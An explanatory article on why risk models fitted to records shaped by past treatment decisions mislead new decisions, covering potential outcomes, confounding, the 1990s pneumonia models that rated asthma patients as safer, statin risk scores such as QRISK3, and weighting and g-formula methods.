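# Why models trained under existing conditions misjudge outcomes when a decision changes those conditions

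## Why a forecast under existing practice can mislead a decision

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, for estimating what will happen to a person from facts about them. Hospitals use such models to estimate the risk of a heart attack, courts to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, schools to predict which students will drop out, and lenders to predict which borrowers will default. Somebody usually then acts on the estimate, as when a doctor prescribes a drug or a judge releases a defendant.

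The outcomes in historical records depended partly on what doctors and judges did at the time. A model fitted to those records therefore predicts what happens to people of a given kind if everyone keeps acting as before. Someone deciding whether to act differently needs to know what would happen if they did. These two outcomes can differ greatly, even when the model passes the usual tests of accuracy.

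### Two predictions for the same person

Let X stand for the recorded features of a person, Y for the outcome, and a for an action such as giving a drug. The *historical policy* is the way people made decisions while the training data were accumulating: which patients doctors treated, which defendants judges released. A *status-quo prediction*, written E[Y | X], is the expected outcome for people with features X if the historical policy continues. (E means the average, and the bar means "given". If Y is 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else, the average is simply the risk.)

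A *potential outcome*, Y(a), is the outcome a person would have under action a, whether or not they received it. If the only treatment is one drug, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, but experiences only one. A *prediction under intervention*, E[Y(a) | X], is the expected outcome for people with features X if they all receive action a. The term comes from medical statistics, where *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses it with the same notation.

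A child welfare worker who takes a call about a child wants to know the risk to that child if the agency does nothing, which is E[Y(0) | X]. The agency's records mix children who got an investigation and services with children who did not, so a model fitted to all of them estimates E[Y | X] instead. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this influence of past decisions on recorded outcomes "decision dependency". The mismatch is sharper in medicine, where doctors may try to improve on past treatment with a model that assumes past treatment will continue (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024, *The risks of risk assessment*). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) finds that systems used to target help or scrutiny more commonly rest on E[Y | X] than on any prediction that takes earlier decisions into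 account.

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital has records on 2,000 patients with the same illness, 1,000 in group H and 1,000 in group L. The outcome is a dangerous complication that a drug can prevent.

| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the drug | 40% | 15% |
| Risk with the drug | 10% | 12% |
| Share who received the drug | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded risk | 13% | 14.7% |

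The last row is calculated from the other three. The rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% in group H and 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 15% = 14.7% in group L. A model trained only on group and outcome will learn these two figures. Its *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, is perfect, since 13% of the patients with a predicted risk of 13% have the complication. But it ranks group H as safer, even though group H's risk without the drug would be 40%, more than two and a half times group L's 15%.

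The hospital now uses the ranking to allocate 1,000 courses of the drug, as many as it gave out before. It gives them to the patients with the higher score, so everyone in group L gets the drug and nobody in group H does. Complications rise from 277 under the historical policy to 520 (400 in group H and 120 in group L). If the hospital had treated group H instead, there would have been 250.

In this example, the group at greater risk without the drug also gains more from it (30 percentage points versus 3). But a third group with a risk of 60% without the drug and 58% with it would have the greatest need and benefit least. Liu and colleagues see reasons to prioritize either need or benefit, and ask agencies to state which they have chosen. To compare the two aims, an agency needs a prediction for each action.

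No accuracy check against recorded outcomes would have caught the hospital's mistake. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, with 0.5 for guessing. On the recorded outcomes, this model has an AUC of about 0.52, which is poor but would rise with more features. On the outcomes patients would have had without the drug, its AUC is about 0.34, which is worse than guessing. It is also badly calibrated for those outcomes, predicting a 13% risk for people whose untreated risk is 40%. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, therefore work out how to estimate a model's errors, AUC and calibration for the outcomes people would have under a specified treatment.

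### Why more records of the same kind do not help

More patients would not fix the hospital's estimate. With 1,000 people in group H, the estimate of 13% has a standard error of about one percentage point. With a million, the standard error falls to about 0.03 points, but the estimate still converges on 13%, not 40%. The hospital cannot detect this gap from features and outcomes alone, because very different drugs could produce the same records. If the drug is useless and the group's risk is 13% with or without it, the recorded rate is 13%. The recorded rate is also 13% if the drug cuts the risk from 85% to 5% and nine in ten patients receive it.

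The Oracle Test, which *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) takes from earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, is a thought experiment that asks what concerns would remain if a model predicted the recorded outcome without error. In the hospital example, the main concern would remain. The model would identify the 130 people in group H who go on to have the complication under the old policy, but not which of the others stayed well because of the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues make the same point about larger datasets and more flexible algorithms, which can improve accuracy without fixing a fault in the structure of the problem. Even *Everything Is Prediction*, which argues that prediction is the basic object of statistics, makes an exception for interventions: "no predictive accuracy bridges the gap without assumptions that are not themselves predictive".

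A different kind of record does help, beginning with who received the drug. If doctors had withheld it from 100 patients in group H chosen at random, about 40 would have had the complication, and the hospital could estimate the untreated risk directly. But doctors seldom choose at random. Suppose half of group H is frail, with an untreated risk of 60%, and half is robust, with an untreated risk of 20%. Suppose also that doctors can see frailty at the bedside but the database doesn't record it. If they withhold the drug only from robust patients, the untreated patients in the records will show a risk of 20%, half the group's true untreated risk of 40%.

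Frailty here is a *confounder*, a factor that influenced both the past decision and the outcome. Confounders can even make a helpful treatment look harmful. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of cardiovascular risk built on the records of more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has normal blood pressure and takes medication to lower it, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The most likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk, so the lower prediction is not a reason for her to stop taking it.

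To estimate E[Y(a) | X], the average outcome if people with features X received action a, from ordinary records, analysts need two main assumptions. *Conditional ignorability* holds if, among people with the same recorded features, the past decision was unrelated to their potential outcomes. *Overlap* holds if people of every relevant kind sometimes received the action. If doctors had given a drug to everyone in a group, for example, the records would contain no information about how that group fares without it. Under both assumptions and some milder ones, such as that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, analysts can calculate E[Y(a) | X] from the records. They can check the records for gaps in overlap, but they cannot confirm ignorability this way because a factor nobody recorded may have influenced both the decision and the outcome. A randomised trial ensures ignorability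 by assigning the action at random, but trials tend to be small and to admit only selected patients.

### Three forms of the problem

The hospital has a record of everyone's outcome, but the rate of that outcome depends on past decisions about who got help, which makes it a policy-dependent outcome. The danger is greatest for people who respond well to help, because the help makes them look as though they never needed it. A model can also overstate risk, as when a court system introduces services that keep defendants out of trouble but the model was fitted to older records. Liu and colleagues call these "zombie predictions", a term they take from Koepke and Robinson.

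In other cases, *past decisions determined whether anyone recorded the outcome*. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Statisticians use the term selective labels for data in which the outcome appears only for people who received one of the possible decisions. The lender's records contain the right potential outcome, repayment given a loan, but only for applicants who were approved, whereas the hospital's records blend two potential outcomes. If loan officers turned applicants down for reasons that appear in the file, and sometimes accepted similar applicants, a model can still learn to predict repayment for them. If they turned applicants down for something they noticed in person that isn't in the file, the model will be too optimistic about applicants of that kind. Guerdan and colleagues treat this case separately from the first, though both can affect the same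 dataset.

The third distortion is *performative prediction*, in which publishing or using a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. The first two distortions are in the data before anyone fits a model, but this one begins afterwards, so it can affect a model that was right on the day of its release. The hospital's score became wrong in this way when staff acted on it and the rate in group H rose from 13% to 40%. A forecast can also make itself come true. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a bleak score, more of those patients die and the score appears correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes this danger.

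### Lucas on economic policy

The invented drug works equally well before and after the hospital changes its rule, but the effects of an economic policy can change with the rule because people adjust to it. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the large statistical models of his day could forecast the next few quarters well and still provide no useful information about the effects of a new policy. Their equations summarised what firms and households had chosen to do, and those choices depended on the policy they expected. For example, a firm that expects an investment tax credit to lapse next year buys its machines now, but it has no reason to hurry if it believes the credit is permanent. Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent but short-lived credit could raise the capital firms want to hold by about seven times as much as a permanent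 credit of the same size. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the factor was about four and a half. Analysts who treated every change in the credit as permanent would be wrong by roughly those factors. Lucas also argued that data from years of steady inflation could show a stable trade-off between rising prices and output, yet a lasting rise in inflation would not increase output, because sellers would come to expect it. He claimed little originality, and credited Frank Knight, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with much of the argument. His remedy was to compare policy rules that people know and understand, since only then can a forecaster hope to predict how they will respond. In the notation above, the a in Y(a) therefore has to stand for the whole rule, not just a single year's tax credit.

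### When the status-quo prediction is the right one

E[Y | X] is still the right prediction when existing practice will continue. If the hospital plans to keep prescribing as it always has and wants to know how many beds to pay for next year, it should plan for 277 complications. The predictions under intervention would mislead it, because they give 550 complications if nobody receives the drug and 220 if everybody does.

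Patients, too, can need different forecasts for different purposes. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) followed 2,045 Dutch patients from the start of dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. They estimated that a 50-year-old on haemodialysis had about a 43% risk of dying within ten years if transplants continued at the recent rate, and a 59–62% risk if no one received a transplant (the range comes from four estimation methods). Someone putting their affairs in order wants the first figure. That figure holds only as long as similar patients receive kidneys about as often as they did in the study, and it would be the wrong baseline for judging how much a transplant helps.

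A decision can also rest on a plain forecast if the action leaves the outcome alone. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders about an umbrella with a ruler who faces a drought and wonders about a rain dance. Write π for the payoff, which depends on the action a and the outcome Y. The effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

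dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The value of an action has two parts. The first is its direct value, which for an umbrella depends on how much it rains, so knowing it requires a forecast of rain. The second comes from the action's effect on the outcome. Umbrellas do not change the weather, so this part is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no direct value, so its value depends entirely on whether dancing causes rain.

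Their real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Recovery is painful, so the operation is worth having only for patients who will live long enough to benefit, and the surgeon needs a forecast of survival. However, the surgery itself can kill, which would bring the second term back. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore excluded deaths in the first month and predicted deaths over the rest of the first year, during which 4.2% of patients died. Their estimate of what Medicare, the public insurer, would gain by offering the operations to other eligible people is less reliable, because they applied a model fitted to patients who had surgery to people who did not. This assumes that any reasons those people did not have surgery, other than those recorded in the insurance claims, were unrelated to how long they would live.

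"Prediction Policy Problems" counts bail among decisions like whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain but doesn't affect it. Guerdan and colleagues say this framing led to the habit of training models on recorded outcomes as if past decisions had not affected them. Their objection is reasonable for bail, because detention changes whether a defendant can commit a new crime before trial.

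## Pneumonia risk models that rated asthma patients as safer

In the mid-1990s the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh, set out to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and many of the milder cases might have been cheaper and more comfortable to treat at home. The group wanted a model that doctors could consult when unsure whether to admit someone. One of its programs found that pneumonia patients in the records who also had asthma were less likely to die, which looked absurd.

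### Eight models and one assumption

The records covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The group trained its models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each record held 46 features that a doctor could know early on, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature; a neural network, which combines features in ways that are hard to interpret; a rule learner; a nearest-neighbour method; a simple Bayesian classifier; a type of decision tree; and two methods that learn networks of dependencies. Each model labelled a set share of patients as likely survivors, and the researchers counted how many of those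 patients had died. When the share was about 30%, fewer than 1.5% of the selected patients had died, for every model. Across all the shares tested, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other.

The rule learner produced rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above a certain level, predict low risk". In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues tuned it to avoid wrongly labelling patients low risk, the more dangerous mistake. When they penalised that mistake 30 times as heavily as a wrong "high risk", the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low risk, and 15 of them died. That met the clinicians' target of about 1%.

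All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so the models estimated the risk of death under the hospital care that similar patients usually got. But the doctor needed E[Y(home) | X], the risk of death if the patient went home. The overlap assumption failed completely because the data contained nobody treated at home.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They thought randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical, because some very ill people would be sent home. They suggested instead randomising which doctors received the model's advice and comparing how their patients fared. They also planned to use a newer dataset that included outpatients to predict outcomes separately for home and hospital care.

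### The asthma rule

The assumption that low-risk patients would remain low-risk outside the hospital is reasonable for many of them. Someone young with a mild infection, for example, will probably live wherever they are treated. But the assumption fails for patients whose risk is low *because* of their hospital care, and asthma patients seem to have been such a group.

The best-known account of the rule is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the project. They recall that the rule learner, trained on one of the pneumonia datasets, had produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The papers of 1995 and 1997 do not mention this rule. Their explanation is that hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often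 than other pneumonia patients.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gave a slightly more cautious explanation. The project's doctors said that asthma patients probably went straight to hospital or even to intensive care, and they thought that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account gives the number of asthma patients who went to intensive care, so the explanation is an informed guess by clinicians, though a very plausible one.

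If that guess is right, an asthma patient sent home loses the benefit of intensive care but keeps at least some of the benefit of having come in early, when the infection was milder. The danger of sending asthma patients home therefore depends on how much each benefit contributed to their better outcomes, which can't be determined from the inpatient records.

### Why the neural network never reached patients

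The group had considered the neural network for a clinical trial. Because the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had almost certainly found it too. Caruana and colleagues say that they could have repaired this fault, but they worried that the network might contain others like it that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The group went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the mistake was visible in a single weight.

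The group gave up less accuracy than one of the reported comparisons suggests. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but a gap of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients. The larger gap matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a separate group of 2,287 patients and a broader outcome than death. Logistic regression did oddly badly in that study, scoring 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. The rule learner, a readable model, scored 0.851, and the difference between that and the network's 0.863 was not statistically significant.

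So no hospital used the network to decide whom to admit, and none of these papers describes an asthma patient harmed because of it. Later retellings have left out other details. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) complain that writers who cite only the 2015 paper present the asthma rule as an unintended consequence of machine learning, as if the model had missed vital context. In their view, the model correctly estimated survival with usual hospital care, which was the question its data could answer, but its users wanted the answer to a different question. The 1997 paper had already stated the assumption linking the two questions.

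### The same pattern in a newer model

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. This kind of model fits a curve for each feature, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds the curves together. Theirs also included a few terms for pairs of features, and a doctor could still inspect every term. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees.

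The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspected that these patients, like asthma patients, had received earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers called for further investigation before anyone removed or edited those terms.

Such interpretations depend heavily on how features are labeled, as the chest pain term shows. The 2015 paper calls the feature "history of chest pain", but the corresponding entry in the 1997 list is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If both names refer to the same column, the term describes a symptom of the current illness, and the explanation that these patients were already under a doctor's care fits less well.

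### Four repairs

Caruana and colleagues mention several ways to correct the asthma problem. To compare them, suppose the model puts an asthma patient's risk of death at 10% before it takes account of asthma, and its asthma term multiplies the odds by 0.6. The predicted risk is then about 6%.

*Deleting the feature* can mean setting the asthma term to zero in the finished model or removing asthma from the data and retraining. Setting the term to zero returns the patient to 10%, the risk of a similar patient without asthma. Retraining is worse, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features and can partly stand in for asthma. The model would then underestimate risk for other people who wheeze, and it would have no term labelled "asthma" to reveal the error. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) therefore advised keeping suspect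 features in the model and editing them there.

Even the cleaner version assumes that asthma does not affect the risk at home, which the project's doctors did not believe. A widely known scoring system has the same gap. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived its five risk classes from the same 14,199 inpatients. The version printed by FPnotebook, an online reference for family doctors, gives a patient 30 points for cancer and 10 for heart failure but does not list asthma among past illnesses.

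*Reversing the sign by hand* would multiply the odds by 1/0.6, for a risk of about 16%. That matches the doctors' view that asthma raises the risk, but 0.6 reflects how well asthma patients did in hospital compared with everyone else, and there is no reason why its reciprocal should measure the danger of sending them home. The true risk at home could be 12% or 40%. An editor who picks some other positive coefficient is relying entirely on clinical judgment, which may be good, but is not using the 14,199 records to choose it.

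Dropping asthma patients from the training data keeps the model from directly learning anything false about asthma. But if doctors still use the model on asthma patients, it scores them like similar people without asthma, as it would if asthma were deleted from the model. The hospital could instead decline to score asthma patients and leave the decision to the doctor. That avoids giving them a score the data can't support, but it only helps groups whose problem someone has already noticed.

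*Relabelling the outcomes* means recording every asthma patient as having died, to reflect the intensive care they received. The model would then recommend admission for nearly all of them, which may be the right decision. But its output would no longer be a probability of death, and some of the invented deaths would raise the predicted risk for any patient who wheezes. Caruana and colleagues note that relabelling this way conflates receiving care with dying.

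### What inspection can and cannot find

Reading the model protected patients here by revealing a problem that its test results did not show. But a reader notices a misleading term only if it contradicts what doctors expect. If hospital care had halved deaths among cancer patients, cancer would still have raised the predicted risk, but by too little, and the term would have looked fine. Another term in the 2015 model lowered the predicted risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, probably because doctors skipped the test for people who looked healthy. That term seems sensible, but it depends on the historical policy as much as the asthma term does, and it would mislead a hospital that changed its rules for ordering the test.

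Even after someone spots a bad term in a model, the records cannot show what should replace it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that lets doctors redraw an additive model's curves on screen. In one session, a physician used it to edit a model of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, fitted to records of 26,564 children. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that the dip reflected the timing of treatment, and the physician flattened it so that the model would not make feverish children look healthier than they were.

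The tool recalculates the model's accuracy on past patients after every edit. This helps catch slips, but it can't confirm that raising the predicted risk for asthma patients is correct. Past asthma patients survived more often, so raising their predicted risk will tend to make the model look less accurate, whether or not the new figure is right for patients at home. Edits are easier to verify when an expert can check the answer. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes editing a similar model for finding overshooting tops, the domes of cloud above strong thunderstorms, in satellite images. A meteorologist can check that model's output against the image, but there is no record of how a patient who went to intensive care would have done at home.

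Lasko and colleagues object that the 2015 paper edited the model's weights when it should have pointed out that the model addressed the wrong question. That is a fair criticism of the remedy, but Caruana's later account does say that the unedited model would suit an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care and is wrong for deciding whom to admit. Van Geloven and colleagues use the same case to warn against withholding treatment because a patient's risk is low "under current care".

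### The 2005 follow-up

The newer dataset that Cooper and colleagues had promised in 1997 to use included patients treated at home. Their 2005 paper also replaced death with a "dire outcome": death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. They explained that doctors worry about more than death when they decide where to treat someone, and did not present the change as a correction for the effects of treatment.

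Predicting dire outcomes instead of deaths could still have helped, because an asthma patient who arrived at intensive care with failing lungs and survived would have counted as a success in the old data but as a dire outcome in the new. However, asthma patients would still look low-risk if they went to intensive care as a precaution and recovered, or if prompt treatment on an ordinary ward kept them out of danger. Neither the final rules nor the logistic regression used asthma, although the database recorded it. The new outcome may have removed the link between asthma and lower risk, or 1,601 training patients may have been too few to show it.

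The paper does not give the promised separate predictions for home and hospital. Its neural network used the place of care only as an extra prediction target during training. To estimate the model's benefits, Cooper and colleagues again assumed that hospitalized patients it recommended for home treatment would have had the same outcomes at home. On that assumption, the model would have cut admissions among the 686 test patients from 406 to 292, and they estimated that it could save about $1.5 billion a year nationally.

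The model recommended home treatment for 394 of the test patients, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome. That rate was lower than the rate among the 280 patients whom doctors had treated at home, five of whom (1.8%) had a dire outcome. But the paper's counts imply that 262 of the model's 394 patients were treated at home, with two dire outcomes (0.8%), and 132 were treated in hospital, with three (about 2.3%). The patients whom the model would newly have sent home therefore had the higher rate even with hospital care. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they concern the patients for whom the assumption matters, because their care would change.

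In its defence, the paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The trial is good evidence that such advice can be safe overall when doctors can overrule it, but it does not measure the risk an asthma patient would face at home. That would require estimating risk under a specified treatment, which researchers have since attempted for heart disease.

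## Heart-disease risk scores and patients who start treatment later

Family doctors in the UK use a model called QRISK3 to help decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and helps prevent heart attacks and strokes. The model estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years from facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) says in *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification*, a standard updated in 2025, that doctors should prescribe a statin or another lipid-lowering drug to adults whose estimated risk is 10% or higher.

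A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one, E[Y(0) | X]. QRISK3's training data excluded people already taking statins but included people who started later, and the model does not account for those later prescriptions. Its estimates are therefore status-quo predictions, which hold only if doctors keep starting patients on statins as they did when the data were collected. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a person can score low because similar people began treatment during follow-up.

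Suppose a group of patients has an untreated risk of 11%, 40% of them start a statin soon after their assessment, and statins cut risk by a quarter. The recorded risk is then 0.6 × 11% + 0.4 × 8.25% = 9.9%. A similar new patient scores just below the 10% threshold, so the doctor may not offer a statin, even though the group's rate was under 10% only because some of its patients took one.

### The size of the error

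Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, measured this effect in the records of 1,678,727 people in England. None had cardiovascular disease or had taken statins at the start, but 237,806 (14%) began a statin during a median follow-up of 8.9 years. The researchers fitted one set of models that ignored these prescriptions and another that assumed, based on clinical trials, that a statin cuts risk by 25% from the day a patient starts it.

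Accounting for statins in the model raised the average predicted risk for 65-year-old men from 17.3% to 18.5%. For women of the same age, it rose from 9.9% to 10.4%, crossing the 10% treatment threshold. But few people changed category. Across all ages, the share of men at or above the threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1%, and the share of women from 33.5% to 34.8%. The correction was largest for people in their sixties, many of whom were already above the threshold because of their age.

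The error is small here because only one person in seven started a statin, often partway through, and the drug prevents a minority of events. In the invented hospital described earlier, nine in ten high-risk patients received a drug that prevented three-quarters of complications. The error also depends on the 25% figure. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported a NICE estimate that if 1,000 people with a ten-year risk of 5% took a statin, about 20 of them would avoid heart disease or a stroke. That is about 40% of the 50 expected events, and an effect that large would widen the gap.

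### Three ways of handling treatment, and how each fails

QRISK3 ignores treatment, which is one of three common approaches that van Geloven and colleagues examine. This approach can make treatable patients look safe, as the pneumonia models did with asthma patients. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a doctor might respond with more aggressive treatment than existing care provides, and the model doesn't estimate how the patient would do under that treatment.

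A developer could instead *include treatment as a predictor*, as New Zealand's PREDICT model does with blood-pressure medication. As described earlier, changing one woman's medication entry to "no" in this model lowers her predicted five-year risk from 11% to 8%. Those figures come from the 2024 preprint by van Geloven and colleagues, in which her systolic blood pressure is 120 and her ratio of total to HDL cholesterol is 1.1. In the version published in 2025, she is 75 and has a more ordinary ratio of 3.5, and her predicted risk falls from 15% to 11%.

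Neither drop is a reason to stop the drug, because women who take it are probably more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which PREDICT leaves out. The blood pressure entry is also a problem. Her reading of 120 is probably due in part to the drug and would rise if she stopped taking it, so she is less healthy than a woman who has the same reading without medication.

Including a consequence of the treatment in this way can hide part of the treatment's effect, which statisticians call mediation. For example, a model of COVID-19 deaths fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, probably in part because it also included lung diseases that smoking causes. Its developers warned against interpreting it causally, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers in France nearly excluded smokers from measures to shield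 vulnerable people.

The choice of patients used to fit a model can also mislead. Several models fitted only to heart patients predict a lower risk of death for obese patients than for thinner ones. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients who are not obese are more likely to have some other cause, such as a dangerous genetic condition, which gaining weight would not remove.

The remaining approach is to *restrict the data* to people who did not receive the treatment, or to people who did. If PREDICT's developers had used only people who were not on blood-pressure medication, the model would still have given the 75-year-old a risk of about 11%, based on people who were healthier to begin with. Excluding everyone who starts the drug later adds another error, known as immortal time bias. Someone who has a heart attack in the first year stays in the "never treated" group,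 while someone who stays well and starts the drug in the third year drops out of it, so the group looks sicker than it should.

Restricting the data to treated people is also common. A review of models that predict death among patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, found 58 studies, all of which used only patients already on the machine. Yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

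### Estimating risk without treatment

Let T be the treatment a person received, with T = 1 for a statin and T = 0 for none. For now, suppose that people start treatment at once or never. An analyst needs three assumptions to estimate the untreated risk from ordinary records. The first two, introduced earlier, are conditional ignorability (here, that T is unrelated to Y(0) given X) and overlap (that Pr(T = 0 | X) is always above zero). The third is *consistency*, which means that the recorded outcome of an untreated person is their potential outcome without treatment, so Y = Y(0) whenever T = 0. Consistency fails if one person's treatment affects another's outcome, or if "untreated" covers several different kinds of care.

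The derivation takes two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality follows from conditional ignorability, because untreated people with features X have the same average Y(0) as everyone with those features. The second follows from consistency. Overlap guarantees that there are untreated people to average over. This calculation is the same as restricting the data to untreated people, which van Geloven and colleagues warn against. It is valid only if X contains every confounder, but developers usually choose features for their predictive power.

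An equivalent formula uses everyone's record but gives weight only to the untreated:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[ 1(T = 0) × Y / Pr(T = 0 | X) | X ]

Here 1(T = 0) equals 1 for untreated people and 0 for everyone else. The average of 1(T = 0) × Y given X is Pr(T = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 0], so dividing by Pr(T = 0 | X) leaves E[Y | X, T = 0]. This method is called *inverse probability weighting*. If only a quarter of patients with the same X went untreated, each untreated patient counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar patients who received the drug.

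In an invented example, 1,000 men have the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Some have had a scan that shows fatty deposits in their arteries, which raise their risk and make doctors more likely to prescribe a statin.

| | Clear scan | Deposits | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a statin | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Events among them | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Took no statin | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Events among them | 20 | 20 | 40 |

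If the scan result is part of X, the untreated risk is 20/500 = 4% for men with a clear scan and 20/100 = 20% for men with deposits. The average across all 1,000 men is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%. Weighting gives the same answer. Five-sixths of the men with clear scans went untreated, so each of the 20 events among those untreated men counts 1.2 times. A quarter of the men with deposits went untreated, so each of the 20 events among them counts four times. The total is 24 + 80 = 104 events per 1,000 men.

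A model that used neither statin nor scan data would predict a risk of 8.8% (88/1,000). A model fitted only to the untreated men, also without scan data, would predict 6.7% (40/600). Both figures are below the 10% threshold, although the true untreated risk is above it. Statins cut the risk by a quarter within each scan group, but without the scan results they would look harmful, because 12% of the men who took one had an event, compared with 6.7% of the men who didn't.

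### When a confounder is missing at the time of use

A doctor may want a score before ordering a scan, so the model can't require the result as an input. Developers often respond by deleting the feature from the training data, which in the example produces the 6.7%. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, show how to use such a feature during training without needing it later. If X stands for the features available to the doctor and Z for the confounders recorded only in the training data, then

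E[Y(0) | X] = E[ E[Y | X, Z, T = 0] | X ]

The analyst first fits a model to untreated people using both X and Z. The analyst then fits a second model to everyone in the data, treated or not, to predict the first model's output from X alone. For the invented men, the first model gives 4% and 20%, and the second gives the average across all the men, 10.4%. Guessing the missing scan result from the other features would not work, because a guess based on X adds no information beyond X. Alternatively, as Boyer and colleagues note, the analyst can use Z only to calculate the weights and then fit a single weighted model on X with ordinary software.

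One method relies on a model of the outcome and the other on a model of who gets treated, and either model may be wrong. Coston and colleagues therefore recommend a *doubly robust* method that uses both. It starts from the outcome model's prediction for each person and, for untreated people, adds the weighted difference between the actual outcome and that prediction. The error introduced by the two models is roughly the product of their separate errors, which is much smaller than either error when both are small.

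Coston and colleagues tested the methods on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicting which families the agency would offer services if it investigated. The confounders were race, which they did not want in the final model, and the allegations made in the call, which the agency's software could not process in time. The mean squared error was 0.290 when these were left out, 0.249 with the two-stage method and 0.248 with the doubly robust method. These estimates assume that race, the allegations and the administrative data covered every confounder, so the measured improvement also depends on that assumption.

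### Treatment that changes over time

Patients can revisit the decision to take a statin. In *Prediction under interventions*, Van Geloven (2024) asks what it means for a patient to decide against a drug they could start tomorrow. It is more useful to predict a patient's risk if they take no statin at any point in the next ten years than their risk if they decline one today.

Doctors reconsider whether to prescribe a statin as new test results come in. A high cholesterol reading in year five may prompt a prescription, so it is a confounder for treatment after that date. But the reading also depends on whether the patient took a statin in the first five years. An ordinary regression that adjusts for the reading removes part of the effect of the earlier treatment, and one that omits it leaves the effect of later treatment confounded.

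The *g-formula* solves this by working forward through time. With two periods, let T₀ and T₁ be treatment in each and L the test result between them. The risk for someone who stays untreated throughout is

E[Y(0,0) | X] = Σₗ E[Y | X, T₀ = 0, L = l, T₁ = 0] × Pr(L = l | X, T₀ = 0)

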